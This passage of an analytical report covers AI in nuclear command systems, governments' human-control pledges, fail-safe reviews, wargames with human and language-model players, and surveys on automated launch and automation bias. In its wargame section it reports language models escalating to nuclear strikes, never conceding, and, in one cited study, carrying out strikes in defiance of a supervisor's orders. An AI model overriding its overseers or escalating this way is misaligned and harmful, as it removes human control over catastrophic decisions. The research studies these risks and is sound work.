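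That helps to explain why Scharre and Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026) that nuclear uses of AI were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. They found some progress, for example in protecting nuclear command networks from hackers, but the department was focused on intelligence analysis, planning, operations and office work. Three months later, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* said AI was already being integrated into nuclear systems.

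The two accounts are compatible. Scharre and Depp were answering a question about the Pentagon's priorities, while the Nuclear Threat Initiative counts intelligence analysis, cyber operations and the wider information around a decision as parts of the nuclear problem. The Pentagon used AI for intelligence and planning in the 2026 war with Iran. If officials used the same tools to brief a president in a nuclear crisis, AI could influence nuclear decisions even if nobody had made its nuclear use a priority.

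The evidence for other countries is much weaker. For China and India, *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) had to rely heavily on technical journals, news and industry reports.

| State | What public sources report | Latest public position on human control |
|---|---|---|
| United States | AI in warning, data analysis, maintenance and weapons laboratories | A human stays "in the loop" (2026) |
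| Russia | Perimeter; little reliable detail on newer AI | Human judgement plays a decisive role (2026) |
| China | AI in missile guidance, warning radars and satellites | "Relevant" weapons stay under human control (2025) |
| Britain and France | Interest in AI for warning and decision support | Human control of nuclear decisions (2022; France cited it again in 2026) |
| India | AI in missile production, aircraft imaging and ship management | Nuclear decisions stay under human control (2026) |
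| Pakistan | Little public information | Supports human control and urges others to commit to it |
| Israel and North Korea | Little public information | No comparable commitment known |

Much of what Saalman lists for China, including the DF-26, uses AI for missile guidance, not for deciding when to launch. Better guidance could still worry an opponent, but for the same reasons that any accurate missile would.

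Chinese specialists disagree about the effects, much as Western ones do. According to a 2018 Tsinghua University study that Saalman cites, better reconnaissance could give distrustful governments more credible information, but American tracking of mobile launchers could weaken confidence in China's ability to retaliate. China's November 2025 white paper lists early warning and rapid response among the nuclear capabilities the country is building, which would give its military more uses for AI.

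The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as "racing" to put AI into nuclear command systems. That may be right, but the public record can't confirm it for China or Russia. The uncertainty is itself a problem because a government that doesn't know what its rival has automated may assume the worst.

### What governments have promised

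All five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear powers have now endorsed human control in some form, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. India and Pakistan have made similar statements. The promises differ in how much of the process they cover.

The broadest pledge of human control dates from August 2022, when the United States, Britain and France promised to keep human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to the warnings and advice that leaders receive. The statement by Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024 covers only "the decision to use nuclear weapons", but it was the first time China had explicitly accepted the principle for nuclear weapons. A year later, China's white paper went back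 to "relevant weapons systems", a vaguer phrase that could include nuclear weapons.

American law is narrower than the 2022 promise. Section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. It mentions how the weapons work, how messages from commanders are checked, and the need for human action to carry out the president's decision, but not the information on which the president decides. It also doesn't ban anything. A 2023 bill would have denied funding for any nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control, but Congress didn't pass it.

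Negotiations have also weakened the wording. Shanahan notes that a draft of the American-led political declaration on military AI contained the promise on nuclear weapons, but the final version doesn't mention them. In 2024 a summit in South Korea produced a "Blueprint for Action" that restored the promise. More than 60 countries endorsed the document, but China and India did not.

The UN General Assembly adopted a general resolution on military AI in December 2024, with Russia and North Korea voting against. In late 2025 it adopted another specifically on AI in nuclear command systems, which urged nuclear-armed states to keep those systems under human control. More than 110 states voted for it, but the United States and Russia voted against. Both had accepted human control in their own statements, so they probably objected less to the principle than to other states defining it. General Assembly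 resolutions don't bind governments.

In a comment to the UN, Russia opposed common terms such as "meaningful human control" because international law doesn't define them. Russia is right about the law, though the objection also suits its interests. The US Defense Department's 2012 definition of "in the loop" requires a person to select and authorise each target. A person "on the loop" can only step in to stop the machine. Neither phrase specifies how much the person must know.

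### How a human decision can become hollow

Suppose one program combines radar, satellite and intelligence data and reports that an attack is very probably under way, and a second program ranks three possible responses. The president has six minutes to decide. The president asks the advisers whether they agree, learns that they have all seen the same display, and chooses the top-ranked option. A human made the decision, as the government had promised, but the president had no practical way to reach a different conclusion except by guessing.

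Shanahan (2026), in *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, considers AI's influence on commanders potentially more dangerous than giving it authority over the weapons. AI could speed up decisions and shape what commanders believe, possibly without their knowledge. When American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship in 2026, a chatbot's mistake had reached officials as an ordinary intelligence report.

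The officers of 1979 and 1980 made real decisions because they could call the sensor sites and ask what the equipment there had detected. If future operators at those sites see only the same program's output as the officers, the officers will learn nothing new by calling. A useful test of human control is whether the person deciding can get evidence that hasn't passed through the software, has time to use it, and can reject the recommendation without being punished. Soviet officials reprimanded Petrov, ostensibly for failing to keep his log that night.

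Agahi uses a non-nuclear example to warn against relying on AI-generated assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. On 28 February 2026, during the war with Iran, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The example doesn't establish that AI chose the school, but human approval won't necessarily catch an error in the underlying intelligence.

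The decision may already involve little judgment, however, because a president with seven minutes and a list of prepared strikes has little opportunity to think, even without AI. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that decision support could help by estimating the military and civilian effects of options tailored to the situation. The result might be worse than days of discussion with experienced advisers, but better than what a president could manage now. That seems plausible for damage estimates, which people could check in peacetime. It is much less convincing for judging whether an attack is real, since the software would have no real attacks to learn from.

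Faster analysis may not give the president more time. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop warned that it could speed up the whole conflict, with each side using the minutes it gained to act sooner. They also pointed out that governments could gain time without AI, for instance by changing their plans so that they no longer need to launch quickly.

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) argues that agreements between states must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. As one such safeguard, Shanahan wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. The association's September article proposes technical talks on another, automatic "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. Disclosure is easier to introduce than firebreaks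 because a government can order it alone, but it works only if analysts know which of their sources used AI.

### Fail-safe reviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative recommends that every nuclear-armed state conduct periodic fail-safe reviews. These are comprehensive, independent examinations of a state's nuclear and related systems to find ways a weapon could go off by accident, through a misunderstanding or without authorization. The United States conducted one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in 2021.

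AI makes such a review harder. Reviewers have usually assumed that equipment behaves much as its designers intended and that engineers can test it adequately. Neither assumption is safe for a program whose behaviour comes from training. Private companies now develop the most capable AI systems, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative observes that their staff generally don't understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI. By Shanahan's count, the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems within the nuclear command system. A reviewer would also have to examine the many more systems outside it that feed it information.

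A government can begin a review without waiting for a treaty or trusting a rival. But the findings have to stay secret, since a list of ways to cause a false alarm would help an attacker. A successful review might therefore make a country's forces safer without reassuring its opponent. Governments could still tell one another how they conduct their reviews and which kinds of AI they have decided to keep out of their nuclear forces.

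## Wargames with human players and with language models

A fail-safe review can find faults in a warning system but can't show how leaders would use it in a crisis, so researchers study that with wargames, in which players act as leaders responding to an invented crisis. Armed forces have long used wargames to train officers and explore unfamiliar problems, but they usually play each one only once or twice. With so few plays, if a game ends in nuclear war, nobody can tell whether the new weapon, the scenario or one forceful player caused it.

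### Turning a game into an experiment

Researchers can use a wargame as an experiment by having many groups play the same crisis and changing one feature of it for some of them. They assign players to the versions at random, which should spread cautious and aggressive people fairly evenly. If groups with a new weapon use nuclear weapons more often than groups without it, by more than chance would explain, the new weapon is the most likely reason.

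*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) applied this method to cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. The 580 players formed 115 teams in places including the US Naval War College, Harvard, Norway and Argentina. About 71 per cent of the players were American, and more than half had at least fifteen years of professional experience. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of an invented country and wrote a plan, choosing from sixteen kinds of action.

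Every team faced the same neighbour, which was equally strong and had nuclear weapons. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and declared that it now ruled there. In the second, it invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first. Some teams had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Some learned that the neighbour had a similar weapon to use against them. Others were in both situations, or in neither.

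| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used its cyber weapon, second scenario | Nuclear attack, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapon only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Cyber weapon and weakness | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Weakness only | 28% | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | 0% |

No team launched a nuclear attack in the first scenario. In the second, 81 per cent of all teams put their nuclear forces on alert, and 9 per cent launched a nuclear attack. Almost 90 per cent of teams with the cyber weapon put their forces on alert, while teams with only the weakness were the least likely to do so.

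If the four groups were about the same size, roughly nine teams used nuclear weapons, and all nine had the cyber weapon. If the cyber weapon had made no difference, that would have happened only about once in 700 times. The gap between 21 and 11 per cent amounts to about three teams, so it may be due to chance. The difference in alerts in the first scenario could also easily be due to chance.

The written plans suggest why the cyber weapon mattered. Of the 43 teams that described counterforce attacks in the second scenario, 20 planned to use cyber means alone, 19 combined them with other attacks, such as air strikes, and four left cyber out. Many players considered a cyberattack less provocative than a bombing raid because it was covert. They also trusted the cyber weapon more than they had reason to, since the researchers had described the weapon and the weakness in almost the same uncertain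 terms. Over 30 per cent of the teams without a cyber weapon wrote one into their second plan anyway.

### Confidence was more dangerous than fear

These results support the claim that new technologies make counterforce more tempting. In Schelling's terms, the cyber weapon appeared to reduce R, the damage a state would suffer after striking first, and some teams acted on that.

The results don't support the more common fear that a government will rush to launch if it thinks hackers can disable its nuclear forces. No team's plan included that as a reason for using nuclear weapons. Among players whose team had only the weakness, 60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second thought it had made their team more restrained. Some doubted their weapons would work.

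But the game tested only what teams do when they know about a weakness and have time to discuss it. Players did not face blank screens with only seven minutes to decide whether the blackout meant that missiles were coming. A team that stays calm after reading about a possible cyberattack might behave differently during one.

Some teams also tried to get around the weakness by automating retaliation or giving lower-level commanders authority to launch. One team ordered commanders to retaliate for a successful attack on the command system as well as for a nuclear attack. Under that order, an officer who mistook a broken network for a cyberattack could start a nuclear war. Schneider and colleagues support the finding about delegation and automation mainly with examples from the plans, so it is less firm than the one about nuclear attacks. It fits the claim that cyber operations can make accidental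 and unauthorised nuclear use more likely.

Schneider and colleagues also made the cyber weapon extreme, to see whether cyber operations would matter even in the worst case. They considered such a weapon unlikely to exist unless the target had a highly centralised command system with few backups. They propose spreading command networks over more routes and centres, which would make an attacker less confident.

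### Shooting down a drone

New technology can also reduce the pressure to escalate. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) gave national security professionals a crisis in which an American military aircraft had been shot down. Some groups learned that it was a drone and others that it had people aboard, with everything else the same.

According to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, an account of a talk by Lin-Greenberg, none of the teams that lost a drone in his wargames proposed a retaliatory strike, while every team that lost a crewed aircraft did. He also checked the wargame findings with a survey experiment. A real case from June 2019 is consistent with them. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the expected 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

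Drones may still make clashes more frequent, because leaders risk less by sending them. If drones tripled the number of shootdowns but halved the chance that each one led to retaliation, there would be 1.5 times as much retaliation as before. The wargames did not test for this, because they measured only what happens after a shootdown. Retaliation for one lost aircraft is also far less serious than nuclear war, so the games are evidence about how a crisis starts to grow rather than how it ends.

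### What a game leaves out

Wargame players know that nobody will die, and they don't have to live with the consequences of their decisions. Most have never held high office. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, add that games make players unrealistically inclined to act. The 9 per cent figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the chance that a real government would use nuclear weapons after an invasion.

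Comparisons between versions of a game are safer, because an unrealistic bias that affects every team equally shouldn't create a difference between versions, though it could make an existing one larger or smaller. For example, players eager to try a new weapon might use it more readily than a cabinet would. In the game by Schneider and colleagues, the teams had no live opponent and made one plan per scenario, so no team could discover that the cyber weapon had failed or that the neighbour had noticed it.

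Wargames have some advantages over surveys. In one comparison using the same scenario, 97.5 per cent of wargame players answered questions about the scenario correctly, against 73 per cent of survey respondents. Players also have to persuade one another. One reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive" for pushing to use nuclear weapons. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, think much of the value of wargames comes from this kind of evidence about how and why people reach a decision.

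The equipment used to run a game may also affect the result. Stanford HAI, the university's AI research institute, cites a 2021 finding that wargames with heavy computer automation were more likely to lead to nuclear use. Computers did not necessarily make the players more aggressive, since heavily automated games may differ from others in many ways.

### Language models as players

Language models can play hundreds of games in the time people need for a few. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, all now obsolete, act as the governments of invented countries. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a crisis lasting 14 simulated days, with 27 possible actions ranging from negotiation to starting a conflict. All five models escalated at first, in no predictable pattern, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes.

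The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that offered no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed with the scenario.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two sides were fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

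On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. There were 30 possible actions, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Each action had a score between −95 and 1,000. The models read a description of each action but didn't see its score. The side with the higher-scoring action generally gained territory in proportion to the difference in scores, and a large enough lead won the game. Nine games could last up to 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of between 12 and 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won.

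Each model filled 14 of the 42 places in the games. The table converts Payne's percentages into numbers of places.

| Highest action reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited nuclear use or above | 12 of 14 | 11 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Threat to destroy cities or above | 9 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| All-out nuclear war | 0 | 1 | 2 |

At least one side reached the level of limited nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. Opponents backed down after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and strikes.

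GPT-5.2 played very differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it reached nuclear use in one game out of six and lost every game against another model. With one, it reached nuclear use in all eight games and won six. A safety test without time pressure would have missed this change.

News reports of the 95 per cent figure varied. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), from Payne's university, King's College London, described it as the share of scenarios with nuclear threats. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* reported that about 75 per cent of games involved battlefield nuclear weapons, which is close to the share of players who reached that level (32 of 42).

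The scale gives a threat to destroy cities a score of 850 but a strike on a military target only 450. A game could therefore count as reaching nuclear use when one side had only made a threat. Payne counted three such threats before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so the true share of games with nuclear use may be somewhat below 95 per cent.

### Objections to the scenarios and scoring

The rules rewarded escalation. A model that offered a concession while its opponent advanced would usually lose ground, so the absence of concessions is less surprising than it sounds. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not affect the score.

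Some scenarios also pushed the models towards nuclear use. In one, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that failing to act meant certain destruction; in another, that "all options must be considered" if the alternative was national annihilation. Both scenarios were in the games with deadlines, and Payne accepts that the effects of the deadline and the story therefore cannot be fully separated.

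The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticises a wargame rule meant to imitate the confusion of war. When a model chose any nuclear action, even a mild threat, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the program would replace it with an action up to three steps more severe, but never with a milder one. This happened 46 times in the 21 games and caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. In both cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action, and the game ended before it could explain the mistake to its opponent.

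In the more severe scenario of the human games, only 9 per cent of teams used nuclear weapons, compared with 76 per cent for the models in Payne's games. This gap is no evidence that models are more aggressive, because each human team made one plan, while Payne's games lasted an average of nearly 16 turns. A player with a 9 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would have about a 77 per cent chance of doing so at some point in a game of that length. People might become more cautious over a long game, so the similarity between 76 and 77 per cent doesn't prove that models and people are equally restrained.

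### Why the models escalated

Critics disagree about what caused the escalation. Panda and Reddie suspect the models' training data. Published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Officials express their doubts in private, so those doubts don't appear in the training data.

League and Dawson, of the Livermore laboratory, suspect that the goals a game sets affect whether AI players use nuclear weapons. They had AI players run two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute and describe their moves in their own words instead of choosing from a list. The two countries avoided war, even after one received new short-range nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that country to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

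They ran each version only a few times and warn that they can't tell which difference from Payne's design mattered, the missing goals or the free choice of moves. They propose running one model a few hundred times in one scenario, changing those two features separately. More runs would give a more precise result for that model but wouldn't remove a bias built into the model.

*The Prompt War* (2025) makes the related objection that so much happens in long games between models that researchers can't isolate the simple causes of a decision. Its alternative is to give a model many short descriptions of a possible military intervention and vary details such as public support and expected casualties.

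Two tests from August 2026 also use single decisions. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to choose the last move in a board game between two invented countries. The model's side had nuclear weapons, the opponent had none, and launching guaranteed victory. The instructions contained nothing about civilians or morality, and Touchent tested whether the models would hold back anyway. Most of the nine usually launched, even when their side was already winning.

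In that winning position, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs when the instructions were in English and in none when they were in Japanese. When Touchent added an order to the English instructions to reason only in English, the rate rose to 93 per cent. With an order to reason in Japanese instead, it was 37 per cent. Each version was run only 30 times, but the gaps between 40 per cent and zero and between 93 and 37 per cent are far too large to be chance. An official who added a line about the language of reasoning to a program's instructions would probably not expect it to affect decisions about nuclear war.

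*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models on several kinds of nuclear policy. In 76 of the scenarios, the model advised a nuclear-armed state in a crisis and chose between no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, and a nuclear threat or attack. Each model recommended a nuclear attack in under 2 per cent of its answers. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model.

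All three research projects included GPT-5.2, which gave very different results.

| Test | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 reached nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Long game against a nuclear-armed opponent | 1 of 6 games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Same, but with less time to win | 8 of 8 games |
| Touchent | One move, certain victory, no retaliation | 93–100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | One recommendation, no score | Under 2% of answers |

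Games, runs and answers are different units, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Even so, it makes little sense to ask how aggressive GPT-5.2 is without describing the task. Companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

### Leaders, machines in command and advisers

Games between language models are poor forecasts of what human leaders would do, because a model has no personal stake in the outcome, such as family in a target city. Panda and Reddie argue that such games provide data about language models, not about the people who still decide on nuclear war. Lamparth and colleagues' design suits the question better because people and models faced the same crisis, which shows where models are bad substitutes for people. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) makes a similar comparison with students in four political simulations. Even if the models' choices matched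 the students', that wouldn't establish that a model could predict a president's decisions.

Experiments with human players remain better evidence of how human leaders would act than experiments with language models. The experiment by Schneider and colleagues can show that a cyber weapon changes decisions and in which direction, but it can't be used to estimate the probability of a nuclear war.

Payne's games are more relevant to what might happen if a government gave AI authority over nuclear weapons, because no person approved the models' moves. The objection to the scoring is also weaker here, because a government would have to give such a system some objective and might well choose something like winning. The accident rule is a reasonable stand-in for equipment failure, although real failures can also stop a launch. The games can't provide a failure rate for a real system, which would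 have different instructions, safeguards and information.

A model with authority to act might also ignore its orders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes simulations in which models carried out nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's commands, and better reasoning didn't prevent this. Jensen and colleagues' questions can't detect this behaviour, because their models only made recommendations.

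Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that models already advise human strategists. The tests by Jensen and colleagues fit that advisory role best, and their most useful result is that the models' answers were often inconsistent. They put every question to each model five times, shuffling the order of the options. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option at least once and a non-nuclear one at least once.

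An official who asks a model only once won't notice this inconsistency, but one who wants a particular answer can keep asking until the model gives it, then show colleagues only that answer. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, asking five times will produce at least one such recommendation about two-thirds of the time.

The advice also varied by country. On average, the models recommended nuclear threats or attacks in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and some do threaten to use nuclear weapons early. But an American officer who used a model to predict North Korea's next move might get an alarming answer based partly on the country's reputation.

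Restricting the models to a list of options was a limitation, though apparently not a severe one. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of the crisis questions, the models picked it 19 per cent of the time. Across all the topics, the models mostly used that option to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them. The study has no human answers for comparison, so it can't show whether the models are more aggressive or less consistent than experts.

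No one in these tests had to decide whether to follow a model's advice either. Officials may reject a bad recommendation before it does much harm, but even a mild one could be dangerous if it stops them from looking for a better option. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* recommends more experimental wargames in which people and machines work together under pressure. For example, researchers could run a game like Schneider and colleagues', give half the teams an AI adviser, and compare the two groups' plans.

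## Survey experiments on automated launch and trust in machines

Like experimental wargames, survey experiments randomly assign people to different versions of a story and compare their responses, but each person answers alone. The samples are large enough to detect effects that would not show up among a few dozen wargame teams. Researchers have used them to test whether an automated nuclear threat frightens people more than an ordinary one, and whether people trust a machine's military advice too much or too little.

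### Why a leader might give up control

A threat to use nuclear weapons against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out could be suicidal. Schelling proposed solving this problem by deliberately letting a situation get partly out of control. If two climbers are roped together, neither can convincingly threaten to jump, but one can frighten the other by moving closer to the edge. In a game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver can throw the steering wheel out of the window. The other driver then has to swerve, provided they saw it happen and can still steer.

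In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) apply this reasoning to automated launch. Leaders can already raise the risk of war by putting missiles on alert, delegating authority to officers or staking their reputation on a public threat, but a person still has to decide to fire. A program would launch whenever its conditions were met, regardless of the consequences, unless its designers had programmed it to take them into account. People would still have to build the system, switch it on and perhaps choose not to override it.

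An override makes a threat of automated launch less convincing, because the opponent can expect the leader to use it at the last moment. Safety features such as a delay or a human check therefore also make automated launch less useful for coercion. A leader who makes such a threat wants the opponent to see the extra risk, whereas better sensors and hacking tools mostly raise nuclear risk as a side effect of some other purpose.

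Deterrence and danger can then increase together. Suppose Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens nuclear use if NATO intervenes. Let s be the chance that NATO stays out, p the chance of nuclear use if it intervenes, and a the chance of mistaken nuclear use if it stays out. Then:

overall risk = (1 − s) × p + s × a

The figures in this table are invented.

| | Threat a person must carry out | Automated threat |
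|---|---|---|
| NATO stays out (s) | 50% | 60% |
| Nuclear use if NATO intervenes (p) | 40% | 90% |
| Mistaken nuclear use if NATO stays out (a) | 0.5% | 2% |
| Overall risk of nuclear use | 20% | 37% |

Automation makes Russia more likely to get its way but nearly doubles the risk of nuclear use. Most of the increase comes from cases in which the threat fails and the machine carries it out. The automated threat would have to keep NATO out about 79 per cent of the time for the overall risk to stay at its original level.

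### The Estonia experiments

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea on two samples of the British public and one sample of Members of Parliament (MPs). Their scenario is set in 2030, with Vladimir Putin still in power. Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, and Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version he keeps control of the decision, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's warning sensors detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft.

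Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this line, a measure of the threat's credibility. They also said whether Britain should join NATO allies in crossing it, a measure of the threat's effectiveness. The table shows how answers differed between the automated version and the other.

| Sample | Date | Expected chance of nuclear use | Support for crossing the line |
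|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public | September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower |
| About 1,060 members of the public | February 2024 | Higher | No clear difference |
| 117 MPs | October 2024 | No clear difference | 9 points lower |

Only the first survey found both effects. Its automated version stated that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin, and 20 per cent of those who read it strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read the other version. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that statement from the later surveys because a real system might have an override. The weaker result among the public in 2024 fits the idea that an override undermines the threat. But the MPs, who also read the milder wording, became less willing to intervene.

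The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both versions, so greater belief in the threat can't explain their reluctance. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have expected voters to accept a retreat more readily because the threat was unprecedented. The surveys didn't test either explanation. The nine-point difference also amounts to only about ten people in a sample of 117.

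An earlier version of the study, Schwartz and Horowitz's *Out of the Loop* (2025), compares the nuclear threats with a vague warning that didn't mention nuclear weapons. On a seven-point scale of willingness to back down, an explicit nuclear threat under Putin's control moved the MPs by 0.39 points from their response to the vague warning, and automating the threat moved them by another 0.18. A leader could therefore get about two-thirds of the combined effect by making an explicit threat, without building a dangerous automated launch system.

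In the first survey, automation also added more than 13 points to the public's estimate of the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake even if NATO stayed out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident might help Russia by making its opponents more eager to back down. But backing down protects NATO only from an intended launch, and a mistaken one remains possible as long as the automated system is on. The respondents thought automation raised both dangers by about the same amount, so by their own estimates they had no greater reason to back down. They may have hoped that a retreat would persuade Russia to switch the system off, or they may have found the situation more frightening. A government that expected the system to fire by mistake might instead attack it.

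### Bluffing about a machine

The respondents also read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was on. A real government would be less certain. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), published that August, the same researchers point out that no state is likely to share its launch software, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. If automated threats work, states also have a reason to pretend they have automated. If a government thinks there is only an even chance that the system exists, a 12-point increase in credibility might shrink to about six.

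Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a claim to have automated nuclear launch can have some effect even if the opponent isn't certain it is true. They expect the claim to be more believable from a leader who is losing a war or is known to distrust the armed forces. Announcing it publicly might also help, since the leader's reputation would suffer if it proved false. A successful bluff would give a state some leverage without the risk of a malfunction. The most dangerous case is a true claim that the opponent mistakes for a bluff.

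Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest" and think most leaders are unlikely to automate nuclear use. Those who do might fear a strike that kills the leadership or a rapid conventional defeat, or they might already be losing a war. To discourage automation, Schwartz and Horowitz recommend a treaty against automated launch, the threat of sanctions and stronger second-strike forces. They admit that compliance with the treaty might be impossible to verify. Stronger second-strike forces would reduce the need for systems like Perimeter, but they wouldn't remove an aggressor's temptation to use automation to protect a conquest.

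### Who over-trusts and who under-trusts

Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, is one reason to doubt that keeping a person in charge is a sufficient safeguard. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people, partly because their crews routinely relied on automatic settings. The opposite error, rejecting a machine's good advice, is called algorithm aversion. In 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after its crew disregarded correct information from the ship's combat system.

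To find out who is prone to each error, Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten more in which the aircraft's features were partly or fully hidden and they had ten or seven seconds to answer.

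In most of these rounds, participants received advice and could change their answer. The adviser was a human analyst or an AI program that had either been extensively tested and trained or was still being tested. Horowitz and Kahn randomized whether the advice was right.

The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge, familiarity and experience of AI, rose to 25 per cent among those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. On their reading, novices distrust AI, people with some experience trust it too much, and the most experienced come closest to the right balance.

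The switching rates alone can't establish this, because changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right. The most experienced people also switched less than the novices, so they could equally be the most averse to AI. Better evidence is that, among people who had done badly when practising, those with more AI background used the program's advice correctly more often, with the rate rising from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent.

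The task was also hard for the public. On average, respondents got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who can barely tell the aircraft apart has good reason to listen to almost any adviser, but an experienced radar officer may not.

### Cadets and serving personnel

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the earlier public sample who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they checked whether the AI advice was right, using only rounds in which respondents could see enough to tell.

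| Share of all trials compared | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Rejected right AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

After adjusting for other differences, Kahn and colleagues estimated that when the advice was wrong, the public followed it 18 per cent of the time and the cadets 8 per cent. The cadets were no better than the public at accepting right advice. They also paid more attention to evidence of quality, changing their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested, while the young public sample hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

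Military training may explain the difference, but the comparison can't prove it. The cadets were much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right against 52 per cent for the public. The difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for this. But they surveyed the public in 2022, before chatbots became widespread, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. The figure for rejected advice also overstates distrust of AI, since it includes people who were confident in their first answer.

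A larger study tested a more realistic system, a close replica of a real targeting aid, in two experiments with 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel, according to an abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). The researchers found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike might cause heavy collateral damage. Explaining the system's recommendations reduced the aversion and made users evaluate the advice more thoughtfully. But Kahn and colleagues warn that poor explanations can also increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI.

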